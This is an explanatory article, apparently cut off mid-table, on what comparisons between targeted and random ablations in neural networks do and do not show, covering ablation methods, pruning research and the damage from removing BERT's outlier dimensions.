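# What targeted versus random ablation gaps do and do not prove about mechanisms

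## What does a targeted versus random ablation comparison measure?

In artificial intelligence, ablation means removing part of a system and measuring how well the rest performs. The term is an analogy with biology, where researchers removed pieces of an animal's brain and observed which abilities suffered. Ablation is much easier in a neural network because the researcher can overwrite some of the numbers inside it, run it again on the same inputs, and restore the original numbers afterwards.

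Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain a network's behavior by the computations inside it. They use ablation, the removal of parts of the network, to find out which parts matter for which tasks. Suppose a researcher suspects that a few hundred parts of a language model deal with grammar, removes them, and finds that the model gets worse at grammar. That result alone means little, because removing any few hundred parts may make a model worse at most things. So the researcher also removes the same number of randomly chosen parts and compares the damage. The extra damage from removing the suspected parts is the ablation gap, which papers often present as evidence that those parts carry out the computation in question.

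### The parts of a transformer

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits a text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers called the token's hidden state or residual stream. Each position in the list is one dimension. The hidden state then passes through a stack of layers, each of which adds to it. After the last layer, the network converts the hidden state into a probability for every token that might come next.

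Two modules in each layer do the adding. The attention module moves information between tokens. It consists of several attention heads that work side by side, and each head computes three shorter vectors for every token: a query, a key and a value. The head compares one token's query with the keys of other tokens, turns the matches into proportions that sum to one, and blends the values in those proportions. The other module, the multilayer perceptron or MLP, treats each token separately. It multiplies the hidden state by a matrix to get a longer list of numbers, puts each of these through a simple nonlinear function, and multiplies the result by a second matrix to return to the original length. The entries of the longer list are the MLP's neurons. (Some researchers use the word more loosely, for any single number in a layer's internal vectors.)

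Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of mechanistic interpretability, write the work of a layer as a sum. In simplified notation:

h_new = h + Attention(h) + MLP(h + Attention(h))

Here h is the hidden state that enters the layer. Applying the formula at each layer makes the hidden state at any depth the sum of the starting vector and the outputs of all earlier modules. Removing a head or neuron makes sense as an experiment because each one contributes a term to this sum, and that term can be taken out without changing the others, at least until later layers take the altered sum as input.

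The formula leaves out normalization. A transformer rescales the hidden state to a standard overall size before or after each module, depending on the design, and multiplies each dimension by its own weight. The rescaling depends on all dimensions, so changing one very large dimension also changes the scaled values of the rest.

A weight is a number in one of the network's matrices or normalization steps. Training sets the weights, and afterwards they are the same for every text. Activations are the numbers the network computes from a particular text, such as the value of a neuron or a hidden-state dimension. Learned features are directions in the space of activations. Researchers often get them from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rewrite each hidden state as a sum of a few directions from a long list. A component can be a weight, a neuron, a hidden-state dimension,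 an attention head or a learned feature.

### What it means to remove a component

Removing a component's contribution means replacing its value with another. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) formally defines the three common choices of replacement. Zero ablation replaces A(x), the value of component A on input x, with 0. Mean ablation replaces it with the average of A over the task's inputs. Resample ablation replaces it with A(x′), the component's value on another input x′ drawn at random. If a neuron has the value 6 on the current sentence, averages 5 over the task's inputs, and has the value 4.5 on the randomly drawn sentence, the three methods replace the 6 with 0, 5 and 4.5 respectively.

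Li and Janson class all three replacements as total ablation because none of them depends on the current input. Adding random noise to A(x) is only partial ablation, because some of the original value remains. The three replacement methods can give quite different results on the same component, partly because a replacement value may introduce false information into later layers as well as remove the original information.

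To ablate a single attention head, the researcher has to overwrite its output before the attention module's last matrix mixes the outputs of all the heads. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, found existing code that instead overwrote a slice of the module's final output, which removes part of every head's contribution rather than all of one head's.

### Damage and the gap

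Let P be a measure of performance on some task for which higher is better, for instance the percentage of correct answers, or the logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the right answer. The damage from removing a set S of components is

D(S) = P(intact network) − P(network with S removed)

Barez and colleagues define the effect of an intervention in the same way and average it over the inputs that represent a behavior. Li and Janson measure performance as loss, where lower is better, so they subtract in the opposite order. Damage can be negative because networks sometimes perform slightly better with a part missing.

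With a targeted set T, and n random sets R₁ to Rₙ that each contain as many components as T, the ablation gap is

gap = D(T) − [D(R₁) + … + D(Rₙ)] / n

In an invented example, a model answers 80% of questions correctly. With 50 chosen neurons removed, it answers 62%, so D(T) is 18 points. Removing each of ten random sets of 50 neurons instead lowers accuracy by 1, 2, 2, 3, 3, 3, 4, 4, 5 and 13 points, an average of 4. There are three usual ways to report this comparison.

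| Form | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Difference (the gap) | 18 − 4 | 14 points |
| Ratio | 18 / 4 | 4.5 times the random damage |
| Rank | targeted set placed among the ten random sets | 1st of 11 |

The gap, the ratio and the rank are not interchangeable. The ratio depends heavily on its denominator. If the random sets had averaged 0.1 points of damage, the same targeted damage would be 180 times as large as the random damage, although the gap would have grown by less than 4 points. The rank doesn't measure how far the targeted set is from the random sets, but it does reflect the spread among the random sets, which an average hides. If the worst random set had done 19 points of damage instead of 13, the gap would have fallen only from 14 to 13.4, but one random set in ten would have done more damage than the targeted set.

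A rank converts into a p-value, the probability of a result at least this extreme if the targeted set were another random draw. Huang uses the formula (k + 1)/(B + 1), where B is the number of random draws and k is the number that did at least as much damage as the targeted set. In the invented example this gives 1/11, or about 0.09. Ten draws can never give a lower p-value than that, however large the gap, while a thousand draws can give one as low as about 0.001. A paper that reports a striking gap over five or ten random sets may therefore have good evidence for the gap's size, but it has little evidence about how often chance would produce an unusually damaging set.

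### The usual recipe

In the standard procedure, a researcher scores every component by its magnitude, its activity on certain texts, its correlation with some property of the text, or its estimated influence on the answer. The researcher removes the highest-scoring components and measures the damage, then does the same with an equal number of random components, usually with several different draws. Liu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Have Interpretable Narrative Mechanisms*, call an equal-sized random baseline "a recommended and common practice" in the field.

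Yamamoto, Kumon and colleagues (2025), in *Neuron-Level Analysis of Cultural Understanding in Large Language Models*, used this method to look for neurons that support knowledge of different cultures. Their score multiplies a neuron's activation by the gradient, the rate at which the correct answer's probability changes with that activation. To a first approximation, the score equals how much that probability would fall if the activation were set to zero. They subtracted the score each neuron got when the model saw only the answer options, to discard neurons that merely help with the multiple-choice format. They also dropped neurons that scored highly on a reading exercise about country names.

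In gemma-3-12b-it, an open model from Google, this left 8,087 neurons, under 1% of the total. The intact model scored 64.22% on a test of everyday cultural knowledge where guessing would score 25%. Removing the chosen neurons lowered the score to 37.93%, a drop of 26.3 points. Removing the same number of random neurons lowered it to 63.57% on average over ten draws, a drop of 0.65 points. The gap between the two drops is about 25.6 points, and their ratio is about 40. In the larger gemma-3-27b-it, the gap was about 22 points, but removing random neurons slightly raised the average score, from 61.37% to 62.17%, which makes the ratio negative and meaningless.

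The score estimated how much damage zeroing each neuron would do, so zeroing the top neurons should do more damage than zeroing random ones unless the estimate is poor. Yamamoto and colleagues avoided circularity by choosing the neurons on questions about food, work and sport and measuring the damage on questions about education, family and holidays. The gap therefore shows that the neurons' influence carries over to new questions, which the score alone could not have shown.

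Studies draw the random set in different ways. *Do Language Models Encode Knowledge of Linguistic Constraint Violations?* (2026) describes running each sentence three times, first with nothing changed, then with the targeted features zeroed, and then with an equal number of random features from outside the targeted set zeroed. Liu and colleagues drew from the full pool, including the targeted components. The difference is slight when the targeted set is 1% of the pool, because a random set of the same size will share only about 1% of its members with it. When the targeted set is a handful of heads in a small model, an overlap can noticeably raise the average effect of the random ablations.

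The comparison is also useful when it finds almost no gap. *A Study of Crosslinguistic Influence in Language Models* (2026) set to zero the units that its analysis had linked to syntax, then tested the models on BLiMP, a benchmark in which a model should prefer a grammatical sentence to an ungrammatical one. Removing the targeted hidden-state units lowered accuracy, but removing random hidden-state units, over five draws, lowered it by almost exactly as much. Random removals from the attention and MLP modules together lowered it by less than one percentage point. The random sets showed that the models are sensitive to removing hidden-state units in general. Without them, the targeted result might have been taken as evidence that the chosen units handle syntax.

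### What a gap might be taken to show

When a gap appears, a writer may mean any of four things by it. The weakest claim is that the targeted set influences the output. The second is that the set matters for this task in particular. The third is that the model cannot produce the output without the set. The strongest is that the set carries out the steps of a stated algorithm. "These neurons are responsible for X" can mean any of the four, and readers tend to assume the strongest.

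Huang arranges causal claims about components on a ladder of five rungs: correlation, decodability, intervention effect, specific causal contribution and mechanistic role. For an attention head that may help a model copy repeated phrases, correlation means that the head is more active on texts with repetition. Decodability means that a simple classifier can predict from the head's output which word the model should copy. An intervention effect means that removing the head makes copying worse. A specific causal contribution requires that removing the head hurts copying more than it hurts other tasks. Establishing a mechanistic role requires knowing what the head computes and how the rest of the network uses it. In the paper's own GPT-2 experiment, the targeted heads had a larger effect than random heads, and Huang places them on the third rung, intervention effect.

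An ablation gap on a single task also belongs on that rung. It supports the first of the four claims but not the second, because nobody has tested another task yet.

The third claim is harder to assess because "necessary" has a weak and a strong sense. Barez and colleagues call a set of components necessary for a behavior if removing it degrades the behavior, and they score necessity as the fraction of performance lost. For the cultural neurons in gemma-3-12b-it, that fraction is 1 − 37.93/64.22, or about 0.41. A model reduced to pure guessing would reach only 0.61, so the score has to be interpreted relative to chance. In this weak sense, necessity is the damage from ablation expressed as a fraction. The strong sense, that the model cannot get the answer without these components, goes far beyond the measurement, which covers one kind of replacement value and one set of inputs.

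Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, make a similar distinction using Judea Pearl's causal hierarchy, which separates questions about association, the effects of interventions, and what would have happened in a particular case had something been different. In their example, if overwriting activations at some layer changes how often a model refuses harmful requests, this shows that intervening there changes refusal under the tested conditions. It doesn't show that this is *the* refusal mechanism, since other sets of components might pass the same test, or that the effect will hold for new kinds of prompts.

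Damage alone cannot establish the fourth claim, however severe it is. Removing a computer's power supply always stops a spreadsheet from adding, while removing a random screw does nothing. The gap is very large even though the power supply does no arithmetic.

A gap well outside the spread of the random sets rules out the possibility that removing any set of the same size would do the same damage. This can happen, as the hidden-state units in the syntax experiment showed. However, the random sets represent the typical set, not the most damaging one. GPT-2 small, the model in Huang's main experiment, has 144 attention heads and so about 481 million possible sets of five. Even a thousand random draws would probably miss a rare set, chosen by a quite different rule, that does as much damage as the targeted one.

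The random sets match the targeted set only in number. The targeted components may sit in more fragile layers or hold larger values, in which case overwriting them disturbs the network more. Kousar and Zia (2026) raise this problem for whole blocks of an image-recognition network in *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision*. The damage from ablating a block may come mostly from the size of the change and where it enters the network, rather than from losing what the block computed.

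## Why does removing large components do more damage than removing random ones?

A random set that matches the targeted set only in number usually contains smaller components. Engineers have studied the effect of removing smaller or larger components for decades through pruning, which means permanently deleting parts of a network to make it smaller or faster. Their results imply that researchers should generally expect an ablation gap when the targeted components are unusually large, whatever those components compute.

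### The cost of deleting one weight

The basic calculation comes from Le Cun, Denker and Solla, in *Optimal Brain Damage*, a 1989 paper on shrinking a network that read handwritten digits. Let L be the loss, the number that training tries to make small, and let w be one weight. If w changes by a small amount δ, the loss changes by about

g·δ + ½·h·δ²

Here g is the slope, the rate at which the loss changes with w, and h is the curvature, the rate at which the slope itself changes. Setting the weight to zero means δ = −w, so

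change in loss ≈ −g·w + ½·h·w²

Training adjusts each weight until no small change lowers the loss. At that minimum the slope is zero, so the first term vanishes. The remaining term, ½·h·w², is the weight's saliency. It grows with the square of the weight, so at equal curvature h, deleting a weight six times as large raises the loss 36 times as much.

The formula assumes that training has converged, that the loss is roughly quadratic between w and zero, and that deleting several weights raises the loss by the sum of the increases from deleting each one alone. Le Cun and colleagues checked the prediction on a network with 2,578 adjustable parameters. The summed saliencies matched the real increase in error for up to about 800 deletions, or 30% of the parameters. After that, the predicted and real increases diverged, partly because weights interact and partly because deleting larger weights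 takes the loss outside the quadratic range.

In interpretability work the slope often isn't zero. Researchers usually measure damage on a particular task, and a network at the minimum of its training loss need not be at a minimum for that task. The same expansion also applies to an activation a, with a in place of w, but training adjusts weights and not activations, so the slope need not be zero there either. The score that Yamamoto and colleagues used to find cultural neurons was essentially the first term of this expansion. When the slope isn't zero, deleting a component can reduce the loss as well as increase it. Still, the component's size multiplies both terms, so with similar slopes and curvatures, replacing a larger number with zero changes the loss more.

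### Ten weights that do the same job

Suppose a network's output is y = w₁x₁ + … + w₁₀x₁₀, where the ten inputs are independent, each with mean 0 and variance 1. Two of the weights are 3 and the other eight are 0.5. Each term contributes w² to the variance of the output, so the total variance is 2 × 9 + 8 × 0.25 = 20.

Removing the two large weights eliminates 18 of the 20 units. Removing a random pair eliminates 4 on average, because the average weight accounts for 2. If the researcher excludes the large weights from the random draw, removing a random pair always eliminates exactly 0.5.

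| Random pairs drawn from | Targeted damage | Average random damage | Gap | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| all ten weights | 18 | 4 | 14 | 4.5 |
| the eight small weights | 18 | 0.5 | 17.5 | 36 |

Every weight multiplies its input and adds the result to a sum, so the gap reflects only how much each weight adds. The two ratios differ eightfold because of a choice about the random draw, and published studies make that choice differently, as the previous section showed.

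A significance test doesn't show whether the targeted pair computes anything special either. Removing a pair does 0.5 damage if it contains no large weight (28 of the 45 possible pairs), 9.25 if it contains one (16 pairs), and 18 if it contains both (1 pair). The targeted pair contains both, so a random pair has a 1/45 chance, or about 0.02, of doing as much damage. The result is significant at the usual 0.05 threshold, which correctly rules out that the targeted pair is typical.

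The example also fits the saliency formula exactly. If the loss is the average squared difference from the intact output, the slope is zero and each weight's curvature is 2, so ½·h·w² equals w².

### When magnitude is a poor guide

Magnitude ranks weights correctly when their curvatures are similar. Le Cun and colleagues derived the curvature h for a weight w that carries an input x into a unit. On a single example, h is x² times c, the curvature of the loss with respect to the unit's total input. The weight's saliency is then ½·c·(w·x)², so it depends on the product of the weight and its input, scaled by how sensitive the loss is to the receiving unit.

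In the ten-weight example, magnitude no longer predicts damage if the inputs to the two large weights vary only a sixth as much as the others. Each large weight then contributes (3/6)² = 0.25 units of variance, the same as a small one. Removing the two large weights therefore does the same damage as removing two at random, even though they are still six times as large as the rest.

In large language models, some hidden-state dimensions hold values about 100 times the typical size, so a small weight that multiplies one of them can have a large effect. In *A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2023) therefore scored each weight by its magnitude times the norm of its input (the square root of the summed squares of that input over a sample of text), a method they call Wanda. The square of this score is proportional to the saliency from *Optimal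 Brain Damage* when the error in a single layer's output replaces the network's loss.

Sun and colleagues deleted half the weights in the linear layers of the language model LLaMA-7B without retraining it. They measured prediction error as perplexity, where a score of 10 is as bad as guessing evenly among ten tokens. The intact model scored 5.68. Deleting the smallest weights in each layer raised this to 17.29, while deleting those with the lowest Wanda scores in each layer raised it to 7.95. Comparing Wanda scores only among weights that feed the same output lowered the 7.95 to 7.26.

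Pruning by magnitude worked as well as Wanda in a variant that compared only weights reading the same input. Those weights all had the same input norm, so both methods selected the same ones and gave a perplexity of 8.86. Magnitude had done badly across a whole layer because it doesn't account for differences between inputs. Ranking by size fails in an extreme way with the super weight, a single weight whose removal destroys a language model's ability to produce text, although many other weights are larger.

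Interactions between weights can also make the ranking wrong. *Second order derivatives for network pruning* (Hassibi and Stork, 1992) kept the terms for pairs of weights that *Optimal Brain Damage* had dropped, and found that both magnitude and *Optimal Brain Damage*'s simpler saliency often pick the wrong weights to delete. Hassibi and Stork point out that a small weight can be necessary for low error. A weight may also become important only after others are removed. The survey *Methods for Pruning Deep Neural Networks* (Vadera and Ameen, 2021) describes a 2016 method that allows for this by restoring deleted weights if they turn out to matter.

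### Removing the smallest, random and largest parts

Pruning researchers want to do as little damage as possible, so they usually delete the smallest components. They also often compare the result with random deletion, so the pruning literature contains many targeted-versus-random comparisons by people who mostly had no theory about what the components compute.

*Optimal Brain Damage* found the pattern the formula predicts. Deleting the weights with the lowest saliency first raised the error less than deleting the smallest weights first, and random deletion raised it too much to plot on the same graph.

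In *Pruning Filters for Efficient ConvNets*, Li, Kadav and colleagues (2016) compared deleting the smallest, random and largest filters in VGG-16, an image-recognition network. Filters, the network's main components, are small blocks of weights that slide across an image and map where some pattern occurs. They ranked the filters in each layer by the sum of their absolute weights, reasoning that filters with small weights tend to produce weak activations. Deleting the smallest filters preserved accuracy better than deleting random ones in most layers, and in every layer when they deleted 90% of the filters. Deleting the largest made accuracy fall quickly. They concluded that large filters are important, in the sense that the network does worse without them, but didn't claim that large and small filters do different kinds of work.

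Prasanna, Rogers and Rumshisky (2020), in *When BERT Plays the Lottery, All Tickets Are Winning*, ran a similar comparison on BERT, an early transformer that researchers adapt to a task with a short period of extra training, called fine-tuning. They pruned it either by deleting the smallest individual weights or by deleting whole attention heads and MLPs with low estimated influence on the loss, and stopped before performance fell below 90% of the full model's. They compared the remaining "good" subnetwork with one that had the same number of parts, chosen at random, and with a "bad" one made up mostly of the parts that pruning had removed.

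The table gives their accuracies on MNLI, a task in which the model judges whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. The full model scored 0.84, and always giving the most common answer would score 0.35. The last column shows accuracy after they reset the remaining weights to their values before fine-tuning and fine-tuned the subnetwork again.

| What was pruned | Subnetwork kept | Before retraining | After retraining |
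|---|---|---|---|
| Individual weights, by magnitude | good | 0.78 | 0.84 |
| | random | 0.33 | 0.76 |
| | bad | 0.32 | 0.62 |
| Heads and MLPs, by influence | good | 0.76 | 0.80 |
| | random | 0.64 | 0.79 |
| | bad | 0.60 | 0.80 |

Before retraining, a model that kept only its large weights still worked, but one that kept the same number of random weights did no better than always giving the same answer. The gap is much smaller for heads and MLPs, and a difference of 0.12 is weak evidence on its own because the random subnetworks' results varied so much across five runs (a standard deviation of 0.19).

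Prasanna and colleagues then looked for a linguistic function that would explain the surviving heads' success, and found little sign of one. Which heads survived varied widely across the five runs. Heads that survived every run were no more likely than others to have the varied attention patterns that might carry linguistic information (the correlation was 0.015). They acknowledge that classifying heads by how their attention patterns look is a crude test. Combinations of heads might also still have a linguistic function. But the result shows that a procedure can reliably find subnetworks that beat random ones without finding the same parts each time, or parts with a recognizable role.

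### Damage before and after retraining

Retraining nearly erased the differences in the lower half of that table. Mittal, Bhardwaj and colleagues had found much the same for image networks in *Studying the Plasticity in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks using Random Pruning* (2018). They deleted filters from VGG-16 layer by layer, retraining as they went, and compared random deletion with six ways of choosing the least important filters. The intact network classified 69.9% of test images correctly. After they deleted half the filters in each pruned layer, accuracy was 59.3% when they removed the filters with the smallest weights and 56.9% when they removed random ones. Four of the other five criteria did worse than random. The advantage of choosing filters by weight size almost disappeared when they retrained on all the data instead of a tenth. In ResNet-50, another image network, random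 deletion did slightly better.

Chen, Frankle and colleagues found the opposite for individual weights in *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis for Pre-trained BERT Networks* (2020). They alternated between training BERT on a task and deleting the smallest tenth of the remaining weights, then reset the weights that were left to their original values and trained them once more. On MNLI, with 70% of the weights gone, this subnetwork scored 82.6%, as good as the full model, while a randomly chosen subnetwork trained the same way scored 67.5%. On a question-answering task with 40% of the weights gone, the first kind of subnetwork scored 87.7 out of 100 and the random one scored 31.8.

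The two results are compatible because Mittal and colleagues deleted whole filters, while Chen and colleagues deleted single weights. The BERT table above shows the same contrast within one model. After retraining, the good subnetwork led the random one by 0.08 when individual weights were deleted and by 0.01 when heads and MLPs were deleted.

Damage measured after retraining depends on whether the remaining weights can replace the deleted one, so it can be zero even when the original network relied on that weight. In the ten-weight example, suppose one small weight receives the same input x as one large weight. Deleting the large weight removes 3x from the output, an average squared error of 9. Retraining can then raise the small weight from 0.5 to 3.5, which restores the output exactly. If all ten inputs are independent instead, the other weights cannot supply what is missing, and retraining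 recovers nothing.

Damage before retraining measures how much the network, with its current weights, depends on a component, while damage after retraining measures whether the remaining parts can learn to replace it, given some amount of data and time. A claim about how a trained model works is about the network before retraining, so a randomly pruned network's recovery after retraining is not evidence that the deleted parts were unused. Nor does a large gap before retraining provide evidence that only the targeted parts could perform their function.

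Mittal and colleagues also measured accuracy right after each deletion, before the network could recover. Deleting the smallest filters did less damage than deleting random ones in the first four layers, but not in later layers. This is an exception to the rule that size predicts damage, and it suggests that the sum of a filter's weights is a much rougher guide to damage than the magnitude of a single weight.

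The importance of a component also depends on which other components are present. Salim, Rinartha and colleagues (2026), in *The Fragility and Dynamics of LLM Pruning-Recovery Steps*, scored the attention heads and MLP neurons of Llama 3 models before pruning, then rescored those that remained. With 10% removed, the two rankings correlated at between 0.95 and 0.98. With 50% removed, the correlation fell to between 0.69 and 0.77. The most and least important parts mostly kept their ranks, while those in the middle shifted. An importance score therefore describes a component within a particular network, and it becomes less reliable as an ablation removes more of that network.

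### When both the largest and the smallest rows beat random

A recent experiment shows how misleading a random baseline can be even when the targeted components are small. In *Faithfulness to Refusal*, Eswar, Seth and colleagues (2026) set whole rows of weights to zero in five language models, without retraining. Each row produces one number in a matrix's output. They ranked the rows of all layers together by average absolute weight and deleted the lowest or highest 5%. For comparison, they gave every row a random score and again deleted the lowest or highest 5%, which gave two separate batches of random rows. They averaged the results for each random batch over three draws. The table gives the resulting perplexities.

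| Model | Intact | Random rows (two batches) | Smallest rows | Largest rows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 16.5 | 993 and 15,100 | 13,100 | 52,100 |
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | 13.3 | 419 and 882 | 12,700 | 19,600 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 10.6 | 5,647 and 101 | 91,800 | 21,800 |
| Qwen3-8B | 18.6 | 35 and 91 | 17,200 | 1,090,000 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 19.0 | 35 and 44 | 186,000 | 943,000,000 |

Removing the largest rows did more damage than removing random rows in every model. But in four of the five, removing the smallest rows also did more damage than removing either random batch, and in LLaMA-3.1-8B it did more than removing the largest. A model with a perplexity in the thousands has stopped working, so differences among the highest values matter little. A researcher who had tested only the smallest rows would still have found an enormous gap compared with random removal, and might have concluded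 that these rows do something essential.

One likely reason is that a single ranking across all layers can concentrate the smallest rows in a few matrices, whereas random rows spread over the whole network. Many rows are dispensable, but size didn't identify them. When Eswar and colleagues instead ranked rows with integrated gradients, which estimates each row's influence on the output from many gradient measurements, deleting the lowest 5% raised the perplexity of LLaMA-3.1-8B only from 10.6 to 13.3.

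The two random batches for LLaMA-3.1-8B, at 5,647 and 101, also show how much a ratio to random damage can depend on the draw.

### Size as evidence of use

A defender of magnitude-based selection can reply that weights grow large during training because this lowers the loss. On this view, controlling for size discards evidence about which components the network uses.

The argument is strongest when training includes weight decay, which pulls every weight towards zero, so a weight can stay large only if shrinking it would raise the loss. Suppose training minimizes L + ½·λ·w², where λ sets the strength of the pull. At the minimum, the slope of this sum is zero, so the slope of the loss L is g = −λ·w. Substituting this into the first term of the expansion gives −g·w = λ·w², which is never negative and grows with the square of the weight.

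Experiments also support the reply. According to Vadera and Ameen's summary, Han and colleagues (2015) found that the choice of penalty on large weights during training affects how well small-weight pruning works. Penalizing absolute values gave better accuracy immediately after pruning, while penalizing squares gave better accuracy after fine-tuning. The 15-point advantage that Chen and colleagues found on MNLI also means that BERT's large weights held something training could not easily rebuild from a random selection.

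A component's size can be good evidence that the network depends on it, but it is much weaker evidence about what the component does. In the ten-weight example, training might have set two weights to 3 because the right answer depends six times as strongly on those two inputs as on the others. That would be useful to know, but those weights would still be doing the same multiplication and addition as the other eight.

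To support a claim about a particular role, the baseline should therefore include other large components that the researcher did not select for that role. If removing the chosen components hurts the task more than removing equally large ones from similar places in the network, size alone cannot explain the difference. In the example, removing either weight of 3 does the same damage, so the gap is zero. "Equally large" should refer to the component's contribution, such as weight times input, because magnitude alone can mislead. Random sets are still useful for showing how fragile the network is to removals in general.

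Sometimes no size-matched baseline exists. If the targeted set contains both weights of 3, none of the other eight weights is of comparable size, so removing any of them can't separate the effect of the pair's size from the effect of its role. The same problem arises in real networks when a handful of components are far larger than the rest.

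## What did removing BERT's outlier dimensions show?

*BERT Busters* (Kovaleva, Kulshreshtha and colleagues, 2021) reports the best-known ablation gap in a language model. Setting 48 of BERT-base's roughly 110 million weights to zero almost doubled the model's loss, while zeroing 48 random weights of the same kind changed almost nothing. The targeted weights were far larger than nearly all those around them.

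### Two dimensions out of 768

The hidden state in BERT-base has 768 dimensions, and each of the 12 layers ends with a normalization step called LayerNorm. For each token, LayerNorm subtracts the mean μ of the 768 values and divides by their standard deviation σ. It then adjusts each dimension j with two trained weights, a scaling factor γ and a bias β:

output_j = γ_j · (x_j − μ)/σ + β_j

Kovaleva and colleagues counted a dimension as an outlier if, in at least half the layers, its scaling factor and its bias were each at least three standard deviations from the layer's average. In BERT-base, five dimensions had unusual scaling factors, but only two of them, 308 and 381, also had unusual biases.

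To remove a dimension, they set its scaling factor and bias to zero in every layer, so that each layer outputs zero in that dimension for any text. Removing two dimensions this way zeroes 48 weights, two per dimension in each of 12 layers. For comparison, they removed the same number of randomly chosen non-outlier dimensions and averaged the results over 1,000 draws. They measured the loss by hiding 15% of the tokens in Wikipedia text and scoring the model's predictions for them.

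| Model | Weights zeroed | Loss, intact | Random dimensions removed | Outlier dimensions removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-small | 16 | 2.26 | 2.28 | 2.93 |
| BERT-base | 48 | 2.30 | 2.31 | 4.53 |
| BERT-large | 144 | 2.28 | 2.29 | 5.49 |
| Multilingual BERT | 72 | 1.93 | 1.96 | 6.92 |
| RoBERTa | 48 | 1.99 | 2.00 | 7.85 |

This loss is logarithmic, so the differences are larger than they look. Perplexity rises from about 10 to 93 in BERT-base, and from about 7 to 2,600 in RoBERTa, a later variant of BERT. One test passage praised the film *Ghostbusters* for its blend of comedy, [hidden word] and horror. RoBERTa filled in "action" both when intact and with two random dimensions removed, but "dinner" without its two outlier dimensions.

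Chance does not plausibly explain the gap. Besides the 1,000 random draws, Kovaleva and colleagues removed every dimension on its own, which would have revealed any damaging dimension the draws missed. Removing dimension 308 alone raised BERT-base's loss by about 1.0, and removing 381 alone raised it by 0.14. Removing both raised it by 2.23, nearly twice the sum, so the damage from removing one depends heavily on whether the other is present.

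Kovaleva and colleagues also tested a more serious rival explanation, that the damage comes from the size of the weights. They zeroed the 24 largest biases in the model's output LayerNorms, wherever these were, along with the matching scaling factors, and the loss rose to 3.42. The gap against this baseline is about 1.1, half the gap of about 2.2 against random dimensions. Choosing by the largest scaling factors instead raised the loss only to 2.74. They concluded that the damage comes from large weights recurring in the same dimension throughout the network, and not from their size alone.

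That conclusion is reasonable, but the baseline doesn't closely match the targeted removal. Some of the largest biases may belong to dimensions 308 and 381 themselves, which would make the baseline too damaging. But scattered removals may also be milder than removing a single dimension throughout, because a dimension zeroed in one layer can receive new values in the next. Removing another dimension with large weights from all 12 layers would be a closer match. The three dimensions that had unusual scaling factors but ordinary biases (92, 145 and 225) are obvious candidates.

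### Different tasks, different damage

Kovaleva and colleagues also fine-tuned BERT-base on the tasks in GLUE, a collection of language tests, then removed the dimensions. The table shows four of the tasks. In STS-B, the model rates how similar two sentences are. In CoLA, it classifies sentences as grammatical or not, and in SST-2, it classifies film reviews as positive or negative.

| Task | Score, intact | Without 308 | Without 381 | Without both | Both removed before fine-tuning |
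|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| STS-B | 88.8 | −23.4 | −4.4 | −44.1 | −1.6 |
| CoLA | 56.8 | −2.2 | −22.2 | −32.3 | −2.9 |
| MNLI | 84.1 | −2.2 | −13.7 | −27.9 | −1.4 |
| SST-2 | 92.5 | −0.6 | −3.4 | −20.8 | −1.7 |

Removing random pairs after fine-tuning changed these four scores by half a point at most.

The third and fourth columns are only limited evidence that 308 handles similarity and 381 handles grammar. Puccetti, Rogers and colleagues (2022) repeated the experiment with five fine-tuning runs per task in *Outlier Dimensions that Disrupt Transformers are Driven by Frequency*, and the contrast remained but was less sharp. Removing 308 now lowered the CoLA score by 9.6 points instead of 2.2, and the STS-B score without 308 had a standard deviation of 17 points across runs.

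Puccetti and colleagues also found that removing 381 does the most harm in layers 4 to 6, while removing 308 does the most harm near the output. Fine-tuning mainly changes the layers near the output, and they suggest that this offsets part of the damage from losing 308 on most tasks. If so, the different profiles partly reflect where in the network each dimension matters, and need not reflect the kind of language it processes.

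### Removing the dimensions before fine-tuning

The last column of the table limits what we can conclude from the others. When Kovaleva and colleagues zeroed both dimensions before fine-tuning, BERT lost 1.4 points on MNLI instead of 27.9. Across all the GLUE scores, the loss was between 0.7 and 2.9 points.

As with retraining after pruning, the fine-tuned network relies on dimensions 308 and 381, but BERT can learn the same tasks almost as well without them. These dimensions therefore don't hold irreplaceable knowledge about similarity or inference.

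Recovery after fine-tuning doesn't settle what the dimensions were doing. Fine-tuning may have moved their function to other dimensions, or the tasks may never have needed it. Kovaleva and colleagues had expected a strong recovery, because even a BERT with random weights can learn the GLUE tasks fairly well from fine-tuning. Since a network can nearly pass these tasks without pre-training, its scores on them are weak evidence of what two pre-trained dimensions contributed. The researchers also measured recovery only on these tasks, not on predicting hidden words, where the original damage was largest.

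The remaining loss of a point or two is hard to interpret. It appeared on every task, which suggests it is real. However, on RTE, a small inference task, removing dimension 308 before fine-tuning lowered the score by 5.1 points and removing 381 raised it by 4.0. Noise of that size could easily produce or hide a one- or two-point difference on a single small task.

### Outlier dimensions and common tokens

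Puccetti and colleagues proposed that outlier dimensions arise because a few tokens are far more common than the rest in the training text. In BERT-base, the size of the values in dimensions 308 and 381 correlates with how often the current token occurs in that text. This correlation is much stronger than in random dimensions. Zeroing both dimensions makes BERT predict common tokens more often and rare tokens less often.

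Zeroing the two dimensions also removes an attention pattern found in many of BERT's heads, in which nearly every token attends to the same few tokens, often punctuation or the special markers that BERT adds to its input. Puccetti and colleagues suggest that performance on the tasks drops because the network can no longer focus on the markers, but they present this as a hypothesis for further work.

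The correlation with token frequency follows the same pattern across layers as the damage for only one of the two dimensions. For dimension 381, both are highest in layers 4 to 6. For dimension 308, the correlation is strong in the early layers, but removal does the most harm in the late layers. Token frequency may therefore help explain how large the values get without explaining why removing them does harm.

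To test for a causal link, Puccetti and colleagues trained three copies of a smaller BERT from the same starting weights on altered text. The text differed between copies in how often a separator token and common words appeared. The table gives the copies' accuracies on MNLI.

| Training text | Intact | Without the most damaging outlier dimension |
|---|---|---|
| Separator after every sentence | 79.6 | 66.9 |
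| Separator only after every 256 tokens | 79.2 | 47.4 |
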